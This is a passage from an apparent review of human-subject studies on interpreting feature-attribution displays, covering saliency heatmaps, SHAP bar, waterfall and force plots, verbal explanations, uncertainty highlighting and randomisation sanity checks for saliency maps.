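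According to the model's predictions, the correction removed 94.9% of the estimated bias from "Great people!" and all of it from "Horrible service." With real readers, ratings no longer drifted over the course of the experiment, but it is unclear whether the correction caused this, because display order had no significant effect on the ordinary heatmap in this study either. The correction also replaced the old effect of word length with a different one that was just as distorting, and it raised ratings overall, especially for pale words.

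Neither remedy removed most of the other effects. Bars seem the better choice for short texts, since they fix the most consistent problem without changing the scores. Corrected colours lose graphical integrity, because two words with the same score can have different shades. But bars take up space above or below each line, and the English studies used sentences of about 11 words or fewer. A page of text with a bar for every word could be tiring to read.

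### The influence of neighbouring words

Many of the same researchers then studied whether a word's rating depends on the words beside it. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP values.

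The same colour on "York" might look different after a darkly highlighted "New" than before an unrelated word such as "since". To test this, the researchers identified pairs of neighbouring words that belong together grammatically and occur together unusually often. Their statistical model then included the difference between each word's score and its neighbours' scores.

When the scores were random, readers tended to rate a moderately coloured word as more important if it followed a darker word in the same phrase. For example, a dark "New" made "York" seem more important. Psychologists call this assimilation. A darker but unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important than its colour implied, an effect called contrast.

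The pattern was different with SHAP values, where the word to the right within a phrase produced both assimilation and contrast, depending on how dark the rated word was. The researchers suspect that this happened because the SHAP scores of different words depend on one another. In the random-score experiment, two of the three significant neighbour effects only narrowly passed the usual threshold (p = 0.038 and 0.049). The studies are good evidence that neighbouring words affect ratings, but a designer could not use them to predict the direction of the error for a particular word.

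Both experiments reproduced the effects of word length and display order, so word length has now affected ratings in all five experiments. Sentence length and rank had no significant effect in the larger of the two, so the evidence for their effects is weaker than it seemed in 2022.

Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should score single words. A participant in the earlier work similarly complained that in the phrase "took care of it", "it" had its own colour but meant little by itself. One solution is to give the whole phrase one score and one colour, as SHAP's text display sometimes does. This removes colour differences within the phrase, though a long phrase would still have a larger coloured area than a short one.

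Some relationships also connect words that are far apart. Sun describes explanations that score pairs of words or passages, such as a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence for it. A background colour on each word can't show which words belong to which pair, so these explanations need connecting lines, matching colours or some other display.

### Putting the scores into words

Scores can also be described in sentences. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps with two kinds of written explanation. For the first, software filled in templates with the highest-scoring words and phrases. For the second, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 (the model then behind ChatGPT) the text with a score after each word and asked it to explain the prediction. They also tested a display that marked selected words in film reviews as important, without showing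 how important they were.

Ten people with a background in computational linguistics saw the text and one explanation at a time. They guessed which label a classifier had given the text, then rated from 1 to 7 how helpful and how easy to understand the explanation was. Film reviews had two possible labels and news articles had four.

| Display | Film reviews: correct guesses | Film reviews: ease | News: correct guesses | News: ease |
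|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 4.35 | 79.8% | 5.02 |
| Selected words | 85.9% | 4.00 | – | – |
| Template sentences | 87.5% | 4.67 | 79.5% | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 summary | 94.1% | 5.88 | 77.6% | 5.77 |

Participants found the GPT-3.5 summaries easiest to understand and most helpful for both kinds of text, but for news the summaries led to slightly fewer correct guesses than the heatmaps. The templates had no clear advantage over the heatmaps. They were a little easier to understand for film reviews and a little harder for news, and participants rated them less helpful for both.

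The summaries may have done better on film reviews because they hinted at the classifier's label, not because people understood the scores better. GPT-3.5 was given the label, and although the researchers deleted it and close synonyms from the text, the remaining wording could still reveal it. When the classifier was wrong about a film review, GPT-3.5's text cast doubt on the prediction in 55% of cases. If there are only two labels, a hint that the classifier was wrong tells the reader which one it chose, whereas with four labels it rules out only one.

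This would explain why the summaries helped most when the classifier had misjudged a film review. In those cases, people guessed the classifier's label correctly 85% of the time with the summaries, 74% with heatmaps and 64% with templates. The drop from the overall results also fits the idea of substitution, because readers who judge a review themselves tend to choose the right label even when the classifier chose the wrong one.

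The summaries also contained errors. GPT-3.5 changed "good premise" to "bad premise" in one review. In a news article, it described "group" and "growth" as important although they had some of the lowest scores. It interpreted negative scores correctly for all the news articles but for only 72.5% of the film reviews, apparently because it treated negative scores as negative sentiment. A template cannot make these mistakes, since it only copies words the software has selected.

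Written summaries leave out some scores, and Feldhus and colleagues measure a summary's coverage as the share of the total score magnitude that belongs to the words it mentions. In one example, the words in "definitely a girl movie" have scores of 0.75, 0.14, −0.31 and 0.15. A sentence that mentions only "definitely" and "girl" covers 1.06 of the total 1.35, or 79%. GPT-3.5 tended to cover less than the templates because it skipped high-scoring words that would seem unimportant to a person, such as function words, even though a developer may need to see those words.

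Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, studied explanations that were further removed from attribution scores. They first interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake online reviews, and heard about cues such as whether a review described a specific experience and whether its story was coherent. They then prompted a language model to explain a classifier's classifications in terms of these cues, and compared the results with word highlights from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network's layers to the input words.

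In a test with 166 participants, the written explanations scored higher on understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and perceived help with decisions. These ratings show a substantial advantage in plausibility but provide little evidence of faithfulness, because the researchers designed the explanations around the cues people use, and the classifier may have used others. Real and fake reviews often share the same vocabulary, so highlighted words may look arbitrary even when they correctly show what the classifier relied on. Naveed and colleagues say explicitly that they are comparing different kinds of explanation and that they want explanations people can reason with.

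### Colouring a language model's answers

Recent studies have examined coloured highlighting in language models' answers. The colours usually show how uncertain or how factual each part is, so they aren't attributions, but readers still have to interpret the shading behind words.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with prepared AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw each word highlighted in red, with darker shades where the model had been less certain. Other groups saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or no uncertainty information.

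Readers of the word display could not see how the software combined the probabilities of a word's tokens. When a word consisted of several tokens, the software averaged the logarithms of their probabilities before choosing one colour. Suppose "uncertainty" consists of three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 90%. Converted back to a probability, the average is 74%, so the word's displayed uncertainty is 26%, although the middle token's uncertainty is 50%. Averaging makes the text easier to read but can hide a token to which the model gave a low probability.

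Some readers called the word colours an "attention guide" that showed them what to check. Others found them distracting "visual noise", even though they could hide the less uncertain words with a slider and see exact values by moving the cursor over a word. The single score and the diagram received mostly positive comments. Word colours also made people slightly more likely to agree with the AI, without making them more accurate.

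The three displays differed in more than their level of detail. The word colours came from token probabilities, whereas the other two displays used the model's stated confidence, and each had a different visual design. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that real systems differ in the same ways. That makes the comparison realistic, but the word colours might have been better received with another scoring method.

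Highlighting phrases may be a good compromise between highlighting single words and whole answers. In two experiments with 208 participants, *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of showing how factual each part of an answer was. People preferred and trusted a version that coloured every phrase according to its score, and found answers easier to check with it than with plain text. An earlier study, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), found the same preference, but the researchers wrote the answer and its scores by hand. Real scores would contain mistakes, and readers might like the colours less after noticing a few.

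Trust is also a poor guide to which display is best, because people may trust a display more even when it stops them from checking some claims. In *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), a study of 148 people, participants trusted answers more when the system hid or obscured the less factual parts than when it used other strategies, and they thought the answers were just as good.

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to highlight facts in a question and the places in the answer that used them. Under time pressure, the highlights helped people recognise correct answers faster and more accurately, but they also tended to make wrong answers seem right. An answer can copy every number correctly from the question but add two of them when it should subtract, and its highlights would look the same as those in a correct answer.

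## Experiments on charts for tabular data

A loan application has far fewer features than a photograph has pixels, so a chart can give each feature its own bar and print the exact score beside it. Readers no longer have to estimate scores from shades of red, but they still have to work out what a score such as −0.12 means. Researchers have tested whether more elaborate charts help readers interpret these scores, and how people's trust in a model changes when a chart makes the model's behaviour clearer.

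### One prediction in three charts

Before each of their surveys, Kaufman and colleagues introduced the charts with a model that predicts whether someone should wear a coat. In the example, it is hailing, the temperature is 23 degrees and the wind speed is 10 mph. The model's base value (its average output) is 0.638, and its prediction for this weather is 0.861. The three features have attributions of +0.26, −0.12 and +0.08. Adding these to the base value gives 0.858, which differs from the prediction because of rounding.

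In a bar chart, all three attributions start from the same zero line, with positive bars on one side and negative bars on the other. Readers can easily see that the longest bar is a little over twice as long as the next. However, the bars don't show how the attributions produce the prediction, so readers who want the combined effect of two features have to add up the numbers.

A SHAP waterfall plot does the addition for them by starting each bar where the last one ended.

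| Step | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | – | 0.638 |
| Smallest contribution | +0.08 | 0.718 |
| Middle contribution | −0.12 | 0.598 |
| Largest contribution | +0.26 | 0.858 |

The bars no longer share a starting line, which makes their lengths harder to compare. The running totals can also mislead. The total dips to 0.598 only because SHAP adds the smallest contributions first. If it started with the largest, the totals would be 0.898, 0.778 and 0.858, and the chart would never fall below the base value. In either order, the intermediate totals are steps in a sum and not predictions for any real weather.

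A SHAP force plot arranges the same contributions around the prediction. The two positive ones, which total 0.34, lie to its left, and the negative one lies to its right, so the whole bar runs from about 0.52 to 0.98. The base value falls inside the largest red segment, which runs from about 0.60 to 0.86. No segment therefore starts at the base value and ends at the prediction, so a reader can't trace the change from one to the other by following the segments.

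Waterfall plots also need a model that outputs a single number. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) points out that a classifier with several classes gives each feature one score per class, which a single bar cannot show.

### Bars against waterfall and force plots

Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested whether the extra information in waterfall and force plots helps people without a background in AI. Their model predicted house prices in Boston from 12 features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. Each participant answered nine questions about a house shown with one type of chart, then the same kinds of question about another house shown with a different type. The analysis covered 267 people, all recruited on the condition that they had at least a bachelor's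 degree.

Two of the nine questions were about importance, such as which feature contributed most to the price. Four were about direction, such as whether a feature raised or lowered the price. The other three were about additivity, such as the combined effect of two features. The researchers expected the more complex charts to work better, particularly since the waterfall is designed to show how the contributions add up.

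They analysed the answers with a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a correct answer. For importance questions with a bar chart, the log-odds were 1.94, or about seven correct answers for each wrong one. The coefficient for the force plot was −0.74, which means that using it roughly halved those odds. A typical participant's chance of answering correctly fell from about 87% to 77%. Converting the other coefficients in the same way, and averaging over the order of the charts, gives these chances of a correct answer:

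| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The waterfall chart's apparent advantage on additivity is not statistically significant. In a comparison of only the first chart each participant saw, it did no better than the bar chart on any type of question. It did slightly better on direction and additivity when it came second, which Collaris and colleagues interpret as a small learning effect. They planned for enough participants to detect medium-sized differences, so they could have missed a small benefit. But a benefit that small is unlikely to matter much in practice, even for additivity, which the waterfall is designed to show.

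Participants did worse with the force plot mainly when they saw it first. Those who had already used a bar or waterfall chart did not have the same trouble, perhaps because they had learned from it what the scores meant. Someone who sees a force plot in a lender's app usually hasn't had that practice, so the results for the first chart participants saw are probably a better guide to how well such a person would understand it. Participants also took longer to answer importance questions with the force plot and rated it as less informative.

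### Redesigned charts and different readers

Some of the difficulty might have come from layout details that are easy to change. SHAP's waterfall runs from bottom to top, and its force plot puts positive contributions on the left, whereas most charts put them on the right. Collaris and colleagues therefore repeated the study with both directions reversed and analysed the answers of 279 new participants.

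The redesigns brought no notable improvement. The force plot's disadvantage looked smaller, but the evidence for this was weak. Scores on the importance questions were lower than in the first study, even though the bar chart had not changed, so the two groups of participants may have differed slightly. Showing the old and new designs to the same group would have been a better test.

The two studies, with 546 participants in total, found little sign that experienced readers benefited more from the complex charts, although the researchers had expected them to. Participants who reported more knowledge of AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Familiarity with charts made no significant difference. A company therefore can't assume that a force plot that confuses its customers will suit its data scientists.

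The force plot was the only one of the three with a horizontal layout, and Collaris and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain its poor performance. They tentatively recommend bar charts and advise against force plots for explaining single predictions. Bar charts seem a reasonable default, although a waterfall chart would still make sense where readers have to check how the attributions add up to the total.

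### Mistaking a contribution for advice

One of the direction questions asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. The correct answer was that you cannot tell from the chart, but 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall in line with the feature's score. This misreading was a bigger problem than any difference between the charts, and it affects anyone who uses an explanation to decide what to do.

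The inference fails because SHAP compares a feature's current value with its values elsewhere in the data. It does not measure what happens when that value changes, and in a model with thresholds or interactions, a change could raise or lower the prediction. For the same reason, the rejected loan applicant's −2 for years in the job was not a reason to change jobs.

Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants relied on common sense, for example by assuming that more crime must lower house prices. Even if that is true of real houses, the model may have learned a different pattern from its data. Readers of highlighted text seem to do something similar when they rate emotional words as important. A short note beside the chart could warn people that the model may not match their assumptions, but the study did not test one.

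Another question had an unusually low score for a different reason. It asked for the smallest set of features that would lift the price above a certain amount, and many participants chose a set that did so but was not the smallest. If the researchers had accepted these answers, 52% would have been correct. Leaving out both questions did not change the main comparison between charts.

### Understanding and trusting a biased model

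Kaufman and colleagues studied a loan recommendation model with a serious fault for readers to find. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and in a test set it approved 24% of men but only 1.4% of women. The 818 participants, most of them beginners in machine learning or new to it, took part in eleven surveys of about 75 people each, all using the same seven scenarios. One scenario showed side by side a man and a woman whose features differed only in sex, and the model had approved only one of them.

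Six surveys compared six existing displays. Five were mentioned earlier, and the sixth was Anchors, which states a rule of the form "if these features have these values, the model almost always gives this answer". The researchers used the same contributions and feature order wherever a display showed them, so that differences between attribution methods would not affect the comparison.

For each applicant, participants had to identify the model's decision, the most influential feature and the features pushing towards "yes" or "no". The comprehension score was the total number of correct answers. Participants also answered questions about whether the model was fair and how much they trusted it.

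| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The clearest division is between the top four displays, which state the direction and size of each feature's effect and averaged 39.0, and the bottom two, which leave readers to infer both and averaged 23.5. Participants who used LIME praised its table of features and the bars showing the probability of each outcome. About two-thirds of LIME's points came from the questions on direction, so the overall score mainly reflects whether people could tell which way each feature pushed the prediction.

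These questions put ceteris-paribus profiles at a disadvantage, as Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge, because none of them was about how the output would change if a feature changed. A profile would have directly shown the answer to the house-price question that 91% of people misread. Their low score shows that profiles convey contributions poorly, but they may still be the best chart for a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change.

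Participants were not very good at judging their own understanding. The correlation between how well they thought they understood the model and how well they did was only 0.33. Asking users whether an explanation is clear is therefore a weak substitute for testing whether they understand it.

### Why better understanding reduced trust

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Kaufman and colleagues suspected that these people had noticed the bias. They checked with a mediation analysis, which splits a relationship into a direct part and a part that runs through a third variable, here perceived bias.

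Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives −0.63 as the indirect effect of comprehension on trust through perceived bias. The direct effect was +0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Someone who scored ten points higher on comprehension would therefore trust the model about six points less, and perceived bias would account for the whole drop.

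This analysis alone can't show that the charts caused the loss of trust, because sceptical people may study any chart more closely, notice more bias and trust the model less. The researchers therefore ran three controlled experiments, each comparing two groups who saw different displays or models. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

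| What the researchers changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added explicit values to ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Made the bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first experiment, one group saw ordinary profiles, while the other could also hover over a graph to see the prediction and the feature's contribution as numbers. The numbers improved comprehension. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person with the numbers would have outscored about 75% of those without them. The numbers also made people more likely to see the model as biased and less likely to trust it.

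The second experiment used a new display that combined LIME's probability bar and table with a bar like the force plot's. Half the participants saw it with the biased model, and the rest with a model trained to approve similar shares of men and women, and of older and younger people. The fairer model was slightly less accurate (79.0% compared with 81.4%), but people trusted it more.

The third experiment kept the biased model and changed only the display. One version added ceteris-paribus profiles that appeared when the user hovered over a feature, while the other removed the axes to simplify the chart. People who had the extra information perceived less bias and trusted the model more, although it treated women just as badly in both versions. Because the researchers altered both versions, it is unclear whether the profiles distracted people from the bias or the simpler chart made it more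 noticeable.

The reported p-values, mostly below 0.001, make the smaller effects look more certain than they are. With about 75 people in each group, a d of 0.20 between the groups' total scores would normally give a p-value of around 0.2. The tests probably counted several answers from the same person as separate observations. The effect of explicit values on comprehension is large enough to be credible despite this problem, and the effect of fairness on trust probably is too. Confirming the effect of hiding the bias would require a larger study.

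### When less trust is the right result

Lower trust was appropriate in these surveys because the model approved men about 17 times as often as women. People who noticed this had good reason not to rely on it for themselves or others. Trust rose when the researchers made the model fairer. A designer who judged the six existing displays by trust alone would choose ceteris-paribus profiles, whose readers perceived the least bias and had the second-lowest comprehension.

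Participants could perceive bias without correctly detecting it from the chart. Some regarded even the fairer model as discriminatory simply because it used sex and age, and all 19 non-binary participants considered their model discriminatory, whichever version they saw. These are defensible views about what a lender should take into account, but they don't depend on reading the chart correctly. Gender bias in AI is also well known, so people may have been looking for it as soon as they saw sex among the features. A less familiar bias, such as one based on postcode, might be much harder to spot.

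Self-interest mattered more than any change to the display. Participants trusted the model far more (d = 1.26) and perceived much less bias (d = −0.98) if they thought it would give them a loan, or if they expected a rejection and agreed with it. Explanations that reveal discrimination may therefore have little effect on the people who benefit from it.

### Agreement and disagreement between the studies

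The results of both studies favour simple bars. LIME's display, which is built around two-sided bars, did slightly better than the waterfall in the loan surveys. The base value is a large part of what the waterfall adds to bars, but very few of Kaufman and colleagues' participants found it useful. This may help explain why the waterfall did no better than bars for house prices.

The results differ more for force plots. In the loan surveys, comprehension was only one point lower with the force plot than with the waterfall, but in the house-price study the force plot did clearly worse than bars. The number of features may partly explain this, since a force plot puts them all on a single bar, which gets crowded quickly, and the loan model had 5 features while the house-price model had 12. Training may also matter. Kaufman and colleagues gave participants a tutorial and seven scenarios with the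 same chart, and Collaris and colleagues found that the force plot's disadvantage faded once people had practised on another chart. A force plot may therefore be adequate for trained users of a small model.

Both groups of researchers find SHAP's colours awkward. Collaris and colleagues note that using red for positive and blue for negative reverses a common convention and could cause mistakes. Kaufman and colleagues' participants called the colours counterintuitive, and the researchers switched to purple and green for their combined display, partly to help colour-blind readers. But neither study tested the colours separately from the charts' other features. ELI5, which uses the more familiar green and red, scored lower on comprehension than both SHAP charts, so the colours are unlikely to be the main problem.

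There is also weak evidence that waterfall plots can make people overconfident. Cunha (2025), in *Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked 11 people to classify patients using SHAP bar charts, waterfalls or beeswarm plots. The waterfall produced the fewest low-confidence answers but also the fewest correct ones (25%, compared with 41% for the bar chart). With only three or four people per chart, none of the differences in accuracy was significant, and some cases were so hard that nobody got them right. These results are only a reason to measure confidence in larger studies.

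### Averaging attributions into a ranking

Developers who want to know which features matter to a model overall usually use a bar chart that ranks features by mean absolute attribution, the average magnitude of each feature's attributions. SHAP's beeswarm plot orders its rows the same way.

Suppose the lender from earlier has five applicants, with these attributions:

| Applicant | Income | Missed payments | Years in current job |
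|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +8 | +2 |
| B | −10 | +8 | −2 |
| C | +10 | +8 | 0 |
| D | −10 | +8 | +6 |
| E | 0 | −32 | −6 |
| Mean absolute value | 8.0 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| Times it had the largest effect | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The mean ranks missed payments first, but income had the largest effect for four of the five applicants. Applicant E, who missed five payments while the others missed none, contributes half of the total for that feature. Both rankings are correct. A developer looking for extreme cases needs to know about missed payments, while someone explaining a typical decision should start with income.

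In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues found the same problem in a model that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by mean absolute attribution but were among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean (0.43 compared with 0.73) but were in the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by mean but second by range (the difference between a feature's highest and lowest attribution), because a few people had unusually large losses.

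The range can depend on a single person, so the researchers also used a "typical range" that leaves out the top and bottom 5% of scores. In a model of the risk of death, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range. This suggests the white cell count matters for a sizeable group of patients, while a few outliers may account for the red cell count's apparent importance.

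Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers, all of whom used the standard ranking somewhere in their work, although several knew its weaknesses. Seven returned for a second study, in which they examined a model first with the standard ranking and then with three additional rankings based on range, typical range and how often a feature was in the top three.

Five of the seven developers looked for features whose position changed between rankings and investigated why. One traced the high position of capital gains to outliers. Another noticed a group of patients with diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly realistic and probably came from missing or mistyped values. The developers also had beeswarm plots from the start but found the rankings easier to take in.

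The extra rankings made the developers less sure that they understood the model. One said they were no longer certain "which one to trust". Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, because earlier research found that data scientists trust interpretability tools too much. However, the study did not measure whether the developers' conclusions became more accurate, and everyone saw the standard ranking first. Several developers worried about how long comparing four charts would take. A compromise might be to show the standard ranking and flag only the features whose position changes sharply under another statistic.

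### What a global ranking leaves out

Mean absolute values also discard direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *φ-Table* that a feature can be the most important in a model without an overall positive or negative effect. For example, a model of sleep quality might predict worse sleep when a bedroom is either too hot or too cold. Temperature would rank highly, even though a warmer room would be neither better nor worse for sleep overall.

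Their alternative is a table. They select the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values, fit a linear model to the original model's outputs, and list each feature's coefficient with a margin of uncertainty. The table also shows how closely the linear model matches the original. If the match is poor, as it would be for bedroom temperature, readers should not put much weight on the coefficients. The table is more informative than a ranking, but it has many more numbers to interpret, so it probably suits analysts better than the general public.

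Other researchers report several summaries side by side. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that score language models' answers, gives each feature's mean absolute SHAP value, the correlation between the feature's value and its SHAP value, and its average rank across examples. The correlation restores some information about direction, and the average rank limits the influence of a few extreme SHAP values.

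People also use rankings to decide which features to remove, but this can discard features the model uses. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model whose output depends on a feature even though the feature's SHAP value is zero for every real data point. This is possible because SHAP mixes values from different rows of the data. For example, it might combine one applicant's age of 19 with another's 30 years in the same job, and the model's output for this impossible person would affect the scores. In the constructed model, the outputs for such combinations exactly cancel the feature's effect.

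Bhattacharjee and colleagues address this by shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating and averaging the SHAP values. The average then covers unusual combinations of values as well as real ones, and they prove that a small average does justify dropping the feature. Shuffling is less suitable for a general ranking of features, since a feature could score highly because of how the model treats applicants who could not exist.

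The SAGE method uses the same game theory as SHAP, but measures how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy instead of its output. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that even a score designed to be global does not automatically identify the best set of features to keep. For instance, if two columns contain nearly the same information, they may share the credit and both rank low, although removing both would make the model much worse.

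## Tests of whether a convincing display describes the model

A reader who understands a chart perfectly will still be wrong about the model if the chart's scores are unfaithful. People can't judge faithfulness by looking at the chart, so researchers change the model's weights, the input or the training data and check whether the attributions respond as they should.

### Replacing trained weights with random ones

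*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests attribution methods by comparing the maps they produce for a trained classifier and for one with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the two maps are almost the same, the method can't be showing what the trained classifier learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" computed a map for a photograph of a bird using Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. It then replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers and recomputed the map. It repeated this for each block of layers back towards the input, until no trained weights remained after 17 steps. It compared each new map with the original by eye and with several measures, including rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

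Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed, even when every weight was random. This method computes a gradient but discards negative values as it works back through the network, which produces crisp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation, also barely changed. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The bird was still recognisable after several steps of randomisation, and the magnitudes of the scores kept a similar order, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

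In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of training images of digits and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of each digit. The Integrated Gradients maps changed mainly in sign and the digit stayed clearly visible, so an analyst could mistake the maps for legitimate explanations.

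A standard edge detector marks sharp changes in an image without using a model, yet its output looks much like a Guided Backpropagation map. Adebayo and colleagues explain why with a tiny network that slides one small filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the results around it are positive. In a uniform area, either all or none of them are positive, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of positive results differs, so the gradient changes too.

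Suppose the filter has untrained weights of 2, −3 and 2, and a row of pixels has values 1, 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 9, 9. The result is positive everywhere except at the first 9, where it is 2 × 1 − 3 × 9 + 2 × 9 = −7. Pixels well away from the border between dark and light each have a gradient of 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, while the last 1 and the first two 9s have gradients of −1, 4 and −1. A map of the gradients therefore marks the border, even though the filter has learned nothing. People who expect a classifier to use a bird's outline could easily take such edges as confirmation.

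Integrated Gradients preserves the image's structure for another reason. It multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. Adebayo and colleagues kept an image fixed, replaced the gradient with random numbers, and found that the image's structure dominated the product, especially for digits on a black background.

### What dropping the signs hides

Adebayo and colleagues had made a broader claim in a workshop paper earlier in 2018, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They reported that random and trained networks gave similar explanations, both visually and by rank correlation. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent Integrated Gradients, traced the result for that method to two choices in the analysis.

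Dropping the signs of attribution scores can make a trained network and a randomised one look more alike than they are. Suppose the trained network gives four pixels scores of +5, −4, +3 and −2, and the randomised one gives them −5, +4, +3 and −2. The rank correlation between the two lists is −0.8 with the signs, but 1 without them because the absolute values are identical. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs for 50 handwritten digits, the correlation between the trained and randomised networks fell to zero.

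The other choice was to count pixels that score zero whatever the network does. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline all those pixels score zero. Shared zeros inflate rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers that share zeros in half their places have a correlation above 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still ignored signs, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same digit image give roughly the same correlation (0.424), so the remaining correlation reflects the image and not the network.

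The sum of the scores approached zero as the network was randomised, but scaling each map separately hid this change by making the weak scores look as strong as the original ones.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* came out after this reply and reports correlations both with and without signs, so the two groups largely agree on the numbers. The scores respond to the model, but the usual way of displaying them hides much of that response. The defence of the method is therefore also a reason to criticize displays such as Captum's default heatmap, which drops the signs and scales each image separately. Sundararajan and Taly added that they had not shown the method to be trustworthy, and their experiment did not cover Guided Backpropagation.

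### Criticism of the randomisation test

Two maps can also be similar because both are right. Most ImageNet photographs show one object near the centre. An untrained network's map may highlight that object because it stands out, while a trained network's map should highlight it because it determines the label.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks in which the correct map differs from whatever stands out in the image. In one, they put two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups of classes, here the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for an untrained one. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed the test.

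Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods. Their evidence is mainly example images, which show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training but not how reliably it does.

A map passes the test if it changes when the model's weights are randomised. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* points out that a map of pure noise would pass easily, because it would be different each time. The test therefore favours methods with speckled maps, such as the plain gradient, over methods with clean ones. Randomising from the output downwards also leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the later layers are randomised. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomising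 one layer may hardly alter the outputs.

The same paper compared the randomisation test with one that covers parts of the image and measures the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients on the covering test. At least one of the tests must therefore be a poor guide to faithfulness, and later work found problems with both.

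Hedström and colleagues proposed two fixes in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). One uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. The other measures how much more complex a map becomes when all the model's weights are randomized, instead of comparing maps. They developed both further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024).

The result of a randomisation test depends heavily on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with a built-in attribution map. After randomisation, the map's cosine similarity to the original was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure of the test, but the top tenth of the image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative scores. For example, the scores (10, 11, 10) and (11, 10, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.997,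 although their highest scores are in different places. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of a network left one method's rank correlation at about 1.00, while a measure of local structure fell to around 0.5.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather-forecasting models, compared Integrated Gradients maps from trained and random models and, as a control, compared maps from different random models with each other. If the maps mostly reflected the input, the two comparisons should give similar results. But the random models' maps always resembled each other more than they resembled the trained model's maps, which is good evidence that Integrated Gradients responded to training.

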